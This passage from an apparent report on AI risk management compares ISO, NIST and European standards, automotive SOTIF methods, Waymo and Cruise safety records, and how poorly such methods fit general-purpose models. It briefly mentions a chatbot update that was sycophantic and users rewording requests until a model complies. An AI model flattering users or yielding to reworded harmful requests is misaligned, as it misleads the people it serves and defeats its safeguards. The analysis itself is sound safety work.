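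The government can also try to change q. Suppose that rules on testing, disclosure and incident reports cost $0.1 billion and raise the chance of timely evidence from 30 to 80 per cent. The table compares the expected costs, in billions of dollars, for different estimates of how likely the disaster is.

| Choice | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with q = 30% | 0.35 | 3.53 | 14.12 |
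| Adopt evidence rules, then wait | 0.21 | 1.18 | 4.42 |
| Act now | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The evidence rules have the lowest expected loss both for a sceptic who puts the probability at 0.5 per cent and for someone who puts it at 5 per cent. This helps explain why Bommasani's group and Casper's could agree on the rules while disagreeing about much else. Someone who puts the probability at 20 per cent should still want to act at once.

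The numbers can also illustrate each side's best argument. If the evidence rules raise q only to 50 per cent, perhaps because companies don't look for the right things, the expected cost at p = 5 per cent is $2.65 billion, and acting now is better again. But if the government understands the danger so poorly that its early rule prevents only half the damage, and the rule is then too entrenched to improve, acting now has an expected cost of $2 billion + 0.05 × $50 billion, or $4.5 billion. That is worse than doing nothing and hoping for evidence.

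A company that makes this calculation for itself will wait more often than it should. If it pays for the whole safeguard but suffers only a tenth of the damage, waiting costs it 0.05 × (0.6 + 7), or $0.38 billion, at q = 30 per cent. Waiting is cheaper for the company than acting, although society would be better off if it acted.

The hardest number to estimate is q, and it differs from one risk to another. Scams cause many small losses, so evidence builds up while there is still time to prevent most of the harm. The first clear evidence of an engineered pathogen, however, may be an outbreak.

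## From ISO 31000 to the AI standards of ISO and NIST

The process rules that Casper and colleagues favour would require developers to assess the risks of their own systems, but developers would still need to know how. Companies usually find instructions in standards, documents in which experts from many organisations agree on a way of working. Most standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The main international standard on AI risk is based on ISO 31000, which ISO wrote for organisations of every kind and last revised in 2018.

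### An AI edition of a general standard

ISO 31000 sets out eight principles, advice on fitting risk management into how an organisation is run, and the steps, in order, from planning to mitigation. It doesn't list risks, so each organisation supplies its own objectives and works out what could affect them. This lets a bank and a fishing company both use it.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISO 31000 for AI in February 2023. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 23894, keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000 and adds guidance only where the committee thought AI needed it. It adds to five of the eight principles, and these additions mostly concern change and missing information. Some AI systems keep learning after release, so a new risk can appear without anyone altering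 the product. Records of past failures are also short. Under the standard, developers should keep track of what people use their systems for, though contracts and intellectual property may stop them from finding out. They should also consult outsiders, who may notice that the training data represent some people badly, and make the search for previously unknown risks part of routine improvement.

Risk identification takes up about three pages, more than any other step. The organisation looks for what it has to protect, the risk sources, the events they could cause, the safeguards already in place and the consequences. An annex suggests common risk sources. The online summary *ISO/IEC 23894:2023 AI Risk Management* lists seven, all of which could affect a tool that ranks job applicants.

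| Risk source | Example in a tool that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|
| Complex environment | Applicants send CVs in layouts the developers never saw |
| Lack of transparency | A recruiter can't find out why someone ranked low |
| Level of automation | The tool rejects people before anyone reads their applications |
| Machine learning | The tool learns from past decisions that favoured men |
| Hardware | A server fault deletes some of the applications |
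| System life cycle | Nobody tests the tool again after an update |
| Technology readiness | The tool scores facial expressions, an unproven method |

These seven headings are useful prompts, but each is as broad as a subdomain of the MIT repository, so an analyst still has to think of the scenarios. None of the headings mentions people who want to do harm, although fraud is common among recorded incidents. An analyst could put a fraudster under "complex environment", but would be unlikely to think of one from reading that heading.

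### Two meanings of risk

ISO/IEC warn in the same document that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, and the objectives are the organisation's. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI because it puts the protection of people first.

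The list of risks depends on which definition of risk is used. Suppose a retailer uses software to rank job applicants for its shops, and its objectives are to fill vacancies quickly and cheaply. The last column of the table shows the result under a European draft standard that modifies Guide 51.

| What could happen | ISO 31000 | Guide 51 | European draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's supplier goes bankrupt | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
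| The software finds good applicants whom recruiters would have overlooked | Listed as a positive effect | Not listed | Not listed |
| The software ranks women below equally qualified men | Listed if it could delay hiring or cost money, for example through a lawsuit | Listed only if someone's health could suffer | Listed |
| A rejected applicant becomes seriously depressed | Listed only if it could affect the retailer's objectives | Listed | Listed |

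Neither of the older definitions covers the third row well. Unfair rejection isn't an injury, so Guide 51's definition leaves out one of the best-documented harms of AI. ISO 31000 could cover it directly if the retailer counted fair hiring among its objectives, and ISO/IEC 23894 includes fairness in an annex of common objectives. But a company without that objective can follow ISO 31000 conscientiously and identify only threats to itself.

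The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are trying to close this gap with a draft European standard, prEN 18228. The draft text in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* takes its definition of risk from Guide 51 but adds interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm. Such interference counts as harm even if the person loses nothing and never finds out, as with covert surveillance. Damage to property or the environment counts only when it can affect people's health or rights, and risks to the organisation are outside the scope.

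This makes the list more complete, but it also makes the next step harder. Most people would agree that a death is worse than a broken arm, but there is no accepted scale for comparing a hidden breach of privacy with an unfair rejection. The draft specifies no levels of acceptable risk, so providers must set their own criteria. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers still see serious conceptual and practical problems in expressing harms to rights as risks at all.

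### The slow progress of the European draft

Europe already had an AI risk management standard when the new one was taking shape. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the international guidance without changes. But their AI committee declined to develop the new standard jointly with ISO and IEC. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) gives the reason as the "specificities of the European context". The new standard has to support the EU's AI Act, which protects the public, so guidance that starts from a company's own objectives is a poor fit.

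The draft went out for comment in May 2026. The German consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists the planned publication date as 30 March 2027, though this may slip. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The delays were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A separate checklist of AI risks is in preparation, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

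Developing standards faster can lower their quality. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and leaves the comments for the next version. If they use it for prEN 18228, the first edition could omit a risk even though a commenter had pointed it out. Outsiders have also had trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the European Commission on 27 November to make the process more open.

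A bigger gap is that, as of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. The draft's method for identifying risks starts from a system's intended purpose, which suits a hiring tool much better than a model that people can use for almost anything.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI *management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. A company can get certified to this standard, but not to ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, which contain only guidance.

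To meet these requirements, senior managers adopt an AI policy and give people responsibility for carrying it out. The organisation sets objectives, assesses the risks to them, and decides what to do about each one. It must also assess what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, which partly makes up for defining risk in terms of the organisation's own objectives. It compares its safeguards with 38 reference controls and explains any that it leaves out. Then it audits itself, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. An auditor from an independent certification body checks all this by reading records and interviewing staff.

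A certificate is therefore evidence that the routines exist and that staff followed them in the cases the auditor examined. It covers only the products or departments that the company has declared to be in scope. The auditor doesn't test how dangerous a model is, and the standard sets no maximum level of harm. Anthropic, for example, announced its certification in January 2025. A customer can infer that Anthropic has a working procedure for assessing AI risks, but can't tell how many risks it has missed.

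OpenAI might well have passed such an audit just before the sycophantic update, because it had a procedure for approving releases and used it. A demanding auditor could have asked why no release test covered sycophancy, but there is no guarantee that an auditor would.

### How NIST's framework handles identification

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not issue certificates for it. NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, which may be good or bad. It adapted this definition from ISO 31000, but the wording is closer to Guide 51.

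The framework divides risk management into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture. In *Map*, the organisation describes the system and its setting and identifies the risks. In *Measure*, it tests the system and tracks those risks. In *Manage*, it decides which risks to deal with first and acts on them.

Most risk identification happens in the Map function. The team writes down why it is building the system, who will use it, where, and under which laws. It defines the system's task and the limits of its knowledge, weighs the expected benefits against the costs, and looks for risks in software and data from other companies. It then considers the effects on individuals, communities and society. By the end, the team should know enough to decide whether to go ahead with the project, even though no one has calculated a probability yet.

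NIST also includes some risk identification in the later functions. Under Measure, the organisation regularly looks for risks it hadn't anticipated and records any risks it can't measure. Under Manage, it has a procedure for responding to previously unknown risks. This is a sensible response to the completeness problem, since it allows from the start for gaps in the list of risks. OpenAI, by contrast, doesn't track risks that nobody can measure.

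The weakness is that a team has to work out for itself what most of these instructions mean in practice. Ziosi and colleagues find that frameworks of this type leave the dimensions of an impact assessment, such as well-being, fairness and safety, underspecified. They also point out that organisations are supposed to set scope and objectives early and revise them continually, but with frontier AI it is unclear when anyone knows enough to set them initially.

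### The twelve risks of generative AI

NIST offers "profiles" that apply the framework to a particular technology or industry. Its Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, deals with models that produce text, images and other content. President Biden had ordered the work in October 2023. NIST drew on a public working group with more than 2,500 members and on comments on a draft, and settled on twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

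- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents with confidence
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental damage
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- problems in how people relate to AI, such as overreliance and emotional entanglement
- damage to the integrity of information, including disinformation
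- weaker information security, including easier cyberattacks
- violations of intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- faults in components and data from other suppliers

NIST listed only risks that already had a base of empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. A risk could qualify even if researchers had not found it to be large. For biological weapons, NIST cited research in which the models of the time gave little more help than a search engine. For environmental damage, by contrast, it cited an estimate that training one language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York.

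That is defensible, because a risk can grow quickly as models improve, and the weapons entry looks more justified now than it did then. But if research on a risk is enough to put it on the list, the list partly reflects what researchers had chosen to study by 2024. Loss of control doesn't have its own entry, although Bengio and colleagues treat it as one of eight main risks. NIST also published no search protocol or scoring rule, so another team couldn't repeat its selection as they could the MIT team's search.

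The profile listed emotional entanglement as a risk nine months before OpenAI's sycophantic update. But the profile is voluntary, so it didn't require OpenAI to test for that risk.

Political decisions can also change such a list, even without new findings about the risks. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, environmental damage and harmful bias) overlap with those subjects.

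In December 2026, NIST released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2026), where "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The new name is a marked change for an agency that had set aside the risks of more advanced future systems two years earlier. The draft keeps the same four functions, and version 1.0 remains the latest final version.

### The same steps for a narrow tool and a general model

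Ziosi and colleagues observe that most AI risk standards date from before frontier AI and deal mainly with narrow systems. To see why this matters, suppose first that the retailer commissions its own hiring software, which developers train on ten years of applications for shop jobs. The software can only rank applicants. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, write that developers used to build a separate model for each problem like this, so "model and use were effectively one and the same".

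In planning, the retailer can state the intended use as ranking applicants for shop jobs in one country. The system boundary includes the application form, the model and the recruiter's screen. The people affected are the recruiters and about 20,000 applicants a year. Under prEN 18228, people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, so applicants who badly need work deserve particular attention. The retailer also sets the criterion that women's chance of reaching an interview must be at least 80 per cent of men's, a rule of thumb that American regulators use to spot possible discrimination.

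During risk identification, someone notices that recruiters used to mark applicants down for career gaps, and that women have more of these gaps because they more often care for children. This gives a complete scenario, in which the tool learns the penalty from old decisions and ranks qualified women too low, so they miss out on jobs.

The team tests the tool on 10,000 men and 10,000 women with similar qualifications. The tool selects 30 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women for interview. The ratio is 20/30, or 0.67, which fails the criterion. The developers remove the information about gaps and repeat the test. The tool now selects 26 per cent of the men and 24 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.92. The retailer still interviews 5,000 people, but 400 more of them are women.

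The list may have other gaps. Perhaps nobody has considered blind applicants, whose screen-reading software garbles the form. But the retailer knows where to look for them, because there is one form, one decision and one group of applicants.

Now suppose an AI company sells access to a general-purpose model through an interface that lets other firms' programs send text to the model and receive answers. A software firm builds a hiring tool on the model, and the retailer buys that tool instead.

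The AI company has trouble stating the intended use. "Analysing and producing text" is accurate but excludes almost nothing. As Piorkowski and colleagues point out, a false summary may matter little for a film review and a great deal for a legal contract, even though the model's error rate is the same. The company could forbid hiring decisions in its terms of service, but a shop manager could still paste ten CVs into a chat window and ask whom to interview. To cover such cases, the European draft includes "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. This adds only a few scenarios for a narrow tool, but when a model can do most of what people do with text, nearly every use is foreseeable, and the category no longer narrows the search for risks.

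The boundary is just as hard to draw. The AI company knows how it trained the model, the software firm knows what instructions it gives the model, and the retailer knows its applicants. Finding the career-gap scenario might require all three kinds of knowledge. ISO/IEC 42001 expects each organisation to establish its role, for example as a producer, provider or customer of AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI blurs these roles, because some companies hold several at once and customers often retrain the models they buy. There is no standard method for listing who depends on whom. Suppose the software firm tests its tool in March and gets the same ratio of 0.92, and the AI company updates the model in June. The March result may no longer be true, even though neither the software firm nor the retailer has changed anything.

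The affected people can't be counted either. They include every applicant to every employer that uses the model, and everyone affected by its thousands of other uses. Most have no contract with the AI company and may not know it was involved.

Having so many customers also creates a new risk that no single employer can see. Suppose a qualified person applies to five employers, each with its own separately built tool that wrongly rejects 20 per cent of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject this person is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If all five tools use the same model and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20 per cent. Among 10,000 qualified people, the number rejected by all five employers rises from about three to 2,000, yet each employer still measures an error rate of 20 per cent. NIST's profile mentions this danger as "algorithmic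 monoculture", but an employer that follows the steps for its own tool would be unlikely to find it.

The usual kind of criterion for acceptable risk also means little for a general-purpose AI model. American aviation regulators require that the failures most dangerous to a flight have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. This works because flight-hours are similar to one another. An hour of a general-purpose model's use may be spent on children's stories or on decisions about who gets a job, so the same failure rate could lead to very different amounts of harm.

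Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM propose identifying risks separately for the model, its training data, the prompt, the specific use, the context, and the broader area of use, such as hiring. The people who know each part best would identify its risks, and the use would determine which of them matter. A company that buys a model for a second purpose could then keep the list of risks for the model itself and examine only what is new.

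This division of labour is practical, and it would probably have helped the retailer find the career-gap problem. It is less suited to risks that arise between the parts. The monoculture problem, for example, doesn't come from any one employer's use, and only the AI company, which sees all its customers, has much chance of noticing it. The proposal is also an initial design illustrated with an example, so it remains to be shown that people who use it find more risks than they would with an ordinary checklist.

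### Whether following a standard reduces harm

ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, and developers have replaced their models many times since it appeared. That makes it hard to tell whether a change in the amount of harm comes from the standard or from the new models. Older management standards provide better evidence.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared, among nearly 1,000 Californian companies, those that adopted ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, with similar companies that didn't. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined OHSAS 18001, a standard for workplace safety. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, and certification further reduced their injuries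 and illnesses by about a fifth.

So a management standard can reduce harm, at least when safety is its main subject. But factories have long known how workers get hurt, and they can count the injuries. A standard helps them act consistently on what they know. AI developers also neglect some known risks, and ISO/IEC 42001 may well help with those. The factory studies are much weaker evidence that it would help anyone discover a new kind of risk, or notice a harm, such as growing loneliness, that isn't recorded as an accident.

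Supporters of standards can reply that a shared process is useful even without proof that it reduces harm. Ziosi and colleagues mention legal compliance, assurance for outsiders and better internal decisions among the benefits of risk management. In the hiring example, common terms would help the AI company, the software firm and the retailer work out which of them had tested for discrimination. If none had, they could find out before any applicant was rejected. Written records would also let a rejected applicant's lawyer learn who had known about the problem and decided to accept it.

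These benefits depend on people filling in the documents honestly and on somebody reading them. An auditor would catch an empty risk section, like most of those on Hugging Face, but would find it harder to tell when a company has listed familiar risks because they were in the standard's annex. If many companies start from the same annex, they are likely to overlook the same risks.

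## Automated driving and the search for unknown hazardous scenarios

Makers of automated cars can't rely on a shared checklist, because roads present more situations than anyone could list. But they know what the car is supposed to do, and they can count its miles and crashes. Their standards therefore go beyond a general instruction to look for unknown risks and call for statistical evidence that the dangerous situations still undiscovered are rare.

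### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, a car industry standard, covers harm caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For example, a chip in the brake controller may fail, or the controller's software may contain an error. Engineers work out which malfunctions would endanger people, set a safety goal for each, and design the system to meet those goals. The standard assumes that a car is safe as long as it does what its designers intended.

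That assumption is reasonable for a door lock, but not for a system that has to interpret the road. Suppose a car on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. An engineer would find no fault, because the camera delivered a clear picture and the program ran as written. This example comes from ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers such cases under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF.

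ISO 21448 attributes the behaviour to a *functional insufficiency*, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A system may fail to handle an unusual road sign because the specification omits it, or because the camera can't make it out in low sun. The insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition* activates it. In the melanoma example, ChatGPT's tendency to produce fluent falsehoods is the insufficiency, and the user's question about the mole is the triggering condition.

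Harm often requires several insufficiencies at once. Suppose a motorway assistant steers the car using one camera, while a second camera checks that the driver is paying attention. The assistant steers wrongly in one hour out of 10,000, and the second camera misses an inattentive driver one time in 100. If the two errors are independent, an inattentive driver faces both in one hour out of a million. But if low sun blinds both cameras, they may fail together every time, and the figure rises to one in 10,000. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that ISO 21448 requires developers to allow for such links between a scenario and its triggering conditions.

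### The four areas

The standard assigns every relevant scenario to one of four areas, depending on whether the developers know about it and whether it makes the car behave dangerously.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Developers estimate the risk and change the design until it is acceptable | Developers confirm that the car copes |
| Unknown | Developers search for these scenarios and use statistical tests to show that the remaining risk is low | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |

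When developers discover an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes known, and a successful design change then makes it harmless. The unknown hazardous area resembles Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, except that ISO 21448 provides methods for shrinking it. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A thousand scenarios that each occur once a century may matter less than one that occurs every day.

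Some of the methods rely on analysis alone. Engineers go through the sensors, the planning software and the ways people might foreseeably misuse the car, and ask what could go wrong with each and under what conditions. Other methods use a simulator to vary features of a scenario, such as speed, distance and weather, either systematically or at random. Simulating every combination is impractical because the number of combinations grows so quickly as features are added. Ten features with ten values each give ten billion combinations, which would take about 116 days to run at 1,000 simulations a second. With 15 features, it would take more than 30,000 years.

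Developers therefore have to choose which combinations to try, and it helps to know how often each occurs in real traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to learn these frequencies from customers' cars. Monitoring continues after release, when a recorder in the car can save situations in which the system made an emergency manoeuvre or the driver unexpectedly took over.

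Researchers have recently begun using language models to search for unknown hazardous scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI agents to turn descriptions such as "narrow passage" into layouts for a simulator. If a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, engineers record it as a newly discovered hazardous scenario and look for a remedy. Agents can propose far more layouts than a team of engineers could, but the simulator can reveal only the failures it can represent. For example, it won't show what happens to a person trapped under a car unless somebody has modelled that possibility.

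None of these methods solves the completeness problem. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes developers can write a sufficiently complete specification before release. The objection is fair, although ISO added a clause on monitoring in 2022, which allows for some scenarios being discovered after release. But the decision to release a car still depends on showing that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered.

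### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for machine learning

An engineer can check each instruction in an ordinary program against a requirement, but a trained neural network contains no instruction that defines a pedestrian. What it recognises depends largely on the examples in its training data. ISO 21448 covers the insufficiencies of such systems, but developers also need to know how they arise. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both older standards to address this.

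Its most distinctive feature is its treatment of data. Developers set requirements for a dataset, design it, check it and maintain it, much as they would a physical component. They also analyse how flaws in the data could make the car unsafe. For instance, the makers of a pedestrian detector might find that their training images include hardly any people in wheelchairs. They could then require a minimum number of such images, collect more, and test the detector on a separate set. The document also covers what happens after release, including how to collect data from the road and re-approve a retrained model.

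ISO acknowledges that it can't give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Developers instead write an *assurance argument*, which links each claim about safety to the evidence for it. The document doesn't cover hazard analysis, so it can help developers understand why a network misses people in wheelchairs, but they have to use the other standards to work out when missing them would endanger somebody.

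*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a further gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into targets for the AI component, such as a maximum error rate. There is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. One difficulty is that an error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image out of 100 may be safe if the misses are scattered, because the next image arrives a fraction of a second later. If the misses are all of the same person, in image after image, the car may not brake at all. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

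### How many miles are enough

ISO 21448 lets developers derive an acceptable level of risk from traffic statistics. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the usual principle that an automated function should be no riskier than a competent human driver. Human drivers cause few deaths per mile, so it takes a great deal of driving to show that a function meets this standard.

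Suppose a car has a probability F of a fatal crash on each mile. Its chance of completing n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. The 95 per cent upper bound on F is the rate at which a clean record of n miles would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so F = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the "rule of three". It gives the same result as the calculation for unlisted scenarios in the first section. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the underlying formula to American roads for the research organisation RAND. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would have to cover

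n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

That is the minimum. If one person died during the test, the upper bound would be about 4.74/n, and the fleet would need to drive 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are better than people would take even more driving, because chance can easily hide a small difference.

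| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column gives the distance at which a fleet that really is 20 per cent better has an 80 per cent chance of showing it. For deaths, the hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a car's safety before release by test driving alone. They recommended other methods, including simulation and pilot studies, and rules that change as evidence comes in.

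### Waymo's record

Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has almost reached the 275 million miles, mainly by carrying passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, the cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured someone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

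Those figures don't settle the question about deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three fatalities over 270 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of a large improvement. Waymo's comparison also counts deaths together with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark covers all American roads, whereas Waymo compares itself with people driving on city streets, excluding freeways.

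The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo publishes crash rates for each area, here for the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 |
| Austin | 0.70 | 3.35 |
| Atlanta | 0.93 | 6.60 |
| All five | 0.71 | 3.91 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo's rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, but the reduction is 90 per cent in one and 62 per cent in the other because the human rates differ. Waymo calculates those rates from police reports, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adds an allowance for unreported injuries. It doesn't fully adjust for the time of day. But even if every human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo's rate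 would still be lower in all five areas, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to how the benchmarks are calculated.

This is still a company's analysis of its own product. Outsiders can check part of it, because operators must report crashes to the federal government and Waymo publishes the identifiers of the reports it uses. Its competitors are harder to check because, according to IIHS, an American road safety institute, they release few or no mileage figures, and no national rule requires them to. Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, and AI incident databases have the same defect because they count incidents without measuring how much the systems are used.

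Pooling the miles also hides changes in the injury rate. The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system, but Waymo has changed its software, cars and cities over the years. If a faulty update doubled the injury rate during the last five million miles, it would add about four crashes to a total of roughly 157, too few to notice in the average.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

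Under ISO 21448, a car that can't complete its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, and pulling over to the kerb is usually safer than stopping in a lane of traffic. Here the safe response was to stay still. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired, found that several errors led the car to pull over. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had struck her, and miscalculated its own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

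Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 7 November. According to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, Cruise said that a subsystem might make the car pull over after a collision when it should stay still. This could happen if a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. So Cruise had not properly handled the moments after a collision, when a person may still be under the car or in front of it, and the recall changed how the car responds then. Vehicle Safety Recalls, a website that republishes official data, records that Cruise had sent new software to its supervised test cars and would repair the driverless ones before they returned to service.

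Test driving would have been an unreliable way to find this scenario. If something happens once in ten million miles, there is a 90 per cent chance that it won't happen in a million miles of testing. Someone at a desk could have found it by asking when pulling over would be dangerous. An analyst can easily miss that question by concentrating on what the car might hit and treating pulling over as the solution.

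California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, as Cruise acknowledges, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting on the morning after the accident. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later reviewed the company's conduct at Cruise's request. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients also included GM, Cruise's parent company, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. The report is therefore a better source on what Cruise's staff knew than on GM's role. *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (Axios, 2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. Monitoring after release can reveal an unknown hazard, but regulators and other companies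 learn of it only if the operator tells them.

### The same approach for medical devices

Makers of medical devices use ISO 14971, which uses the same definition of risk as ISO/IEC Guide 51. They follow the usual steps of risk management, starting from the device's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep collecting information after the device is on sale. In 2023 the American standards body AAMI and its British counterpart BSI published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. The guidance keeps the same process and highlights problems such as unrepresentative training data, doctors who trust a system too much, and systems that continue to learn in use.

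The skin cancer detector from the first section fits this process well. Its task is clear, a biopsy can show whether it was right, and dermatologists provide a human baseline. It is also easier to test than a car, because developers can collect the rare cases on purpose. If the detector recognises all of 300 confirmed melanomas from hospital archives, then by the rule of three, its miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But this bound applies only to patients like those in the archives. If nearly all of them had pale skin, the detector might still miss many melanomas on dark skin.

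### Which conditions general-purpose AI lacks

Four conditions do most of the work in these examples, and a general-purpose model meets them only in part.

| Condition | Driverless taxi | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| A bounded task | Driving in set areas and conditions | Almost anything people do with text, images or software |
| A measurable harm | Crashes, injuries and deaths | Some harms are countable, but dependence and manipulation are hard to detect |
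| A human baseline | Crash rates of local drivers | Available for some tasks, and different for each |
| Recorded exposure | Miles driven | Companies can count conversations, but one may be far riskier than another |

The lack of a defined boundary matters most, because the other three conditions depend on it. ISO 21448 uses the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as certain streets in dry weather. Once developers have defined this domain, they can say which crashes count, which human drivers to compare the car with, and which miles are relevant. A developer who can't say what a model is for has no single harm to count and no single group of people to compare the model with.

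Suppose testers hold three million conversations with a chatbot and see no dangerous answer. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one dangerous answer per million conversations. If the public then holds a billion conversations a day, the test result is still consistent with 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The bound holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of the real ones, and people may find new uses for the chatbot within weeks.

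The bound doesn't hold against someone trying to cause harm, because that person doesn't choose questions at random. They keep rewording a request until the model complies, and can then share the wording with others. ISO 21448 avoids this problem by excluding cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, and car makers use a separate standard for security. Developers of general-purpose models can't exclude misuse so easily, because so many recorded AI incidents involve it.

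Some of the method still applies to general-purpose AI. ISO 21448 requires developers to evaluate every hazardous scenario they know about, and that rule doesn't depend on miles driven or a human baseline. OpenAI's staff knew about sycophancy before the April 2025 update, so under such a rule they would have had to test for it before the release. Companies can also restore some of the conditions the method relies on by restricting what a product does. A clinic that uses a general-purpose model only to book appointments can block other requests, count the bookings, and compare the model's errors with the receptionists'. The company that sells the model can't do this for all its customers at once.

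## System-theoretic hazard analysis applied to AI

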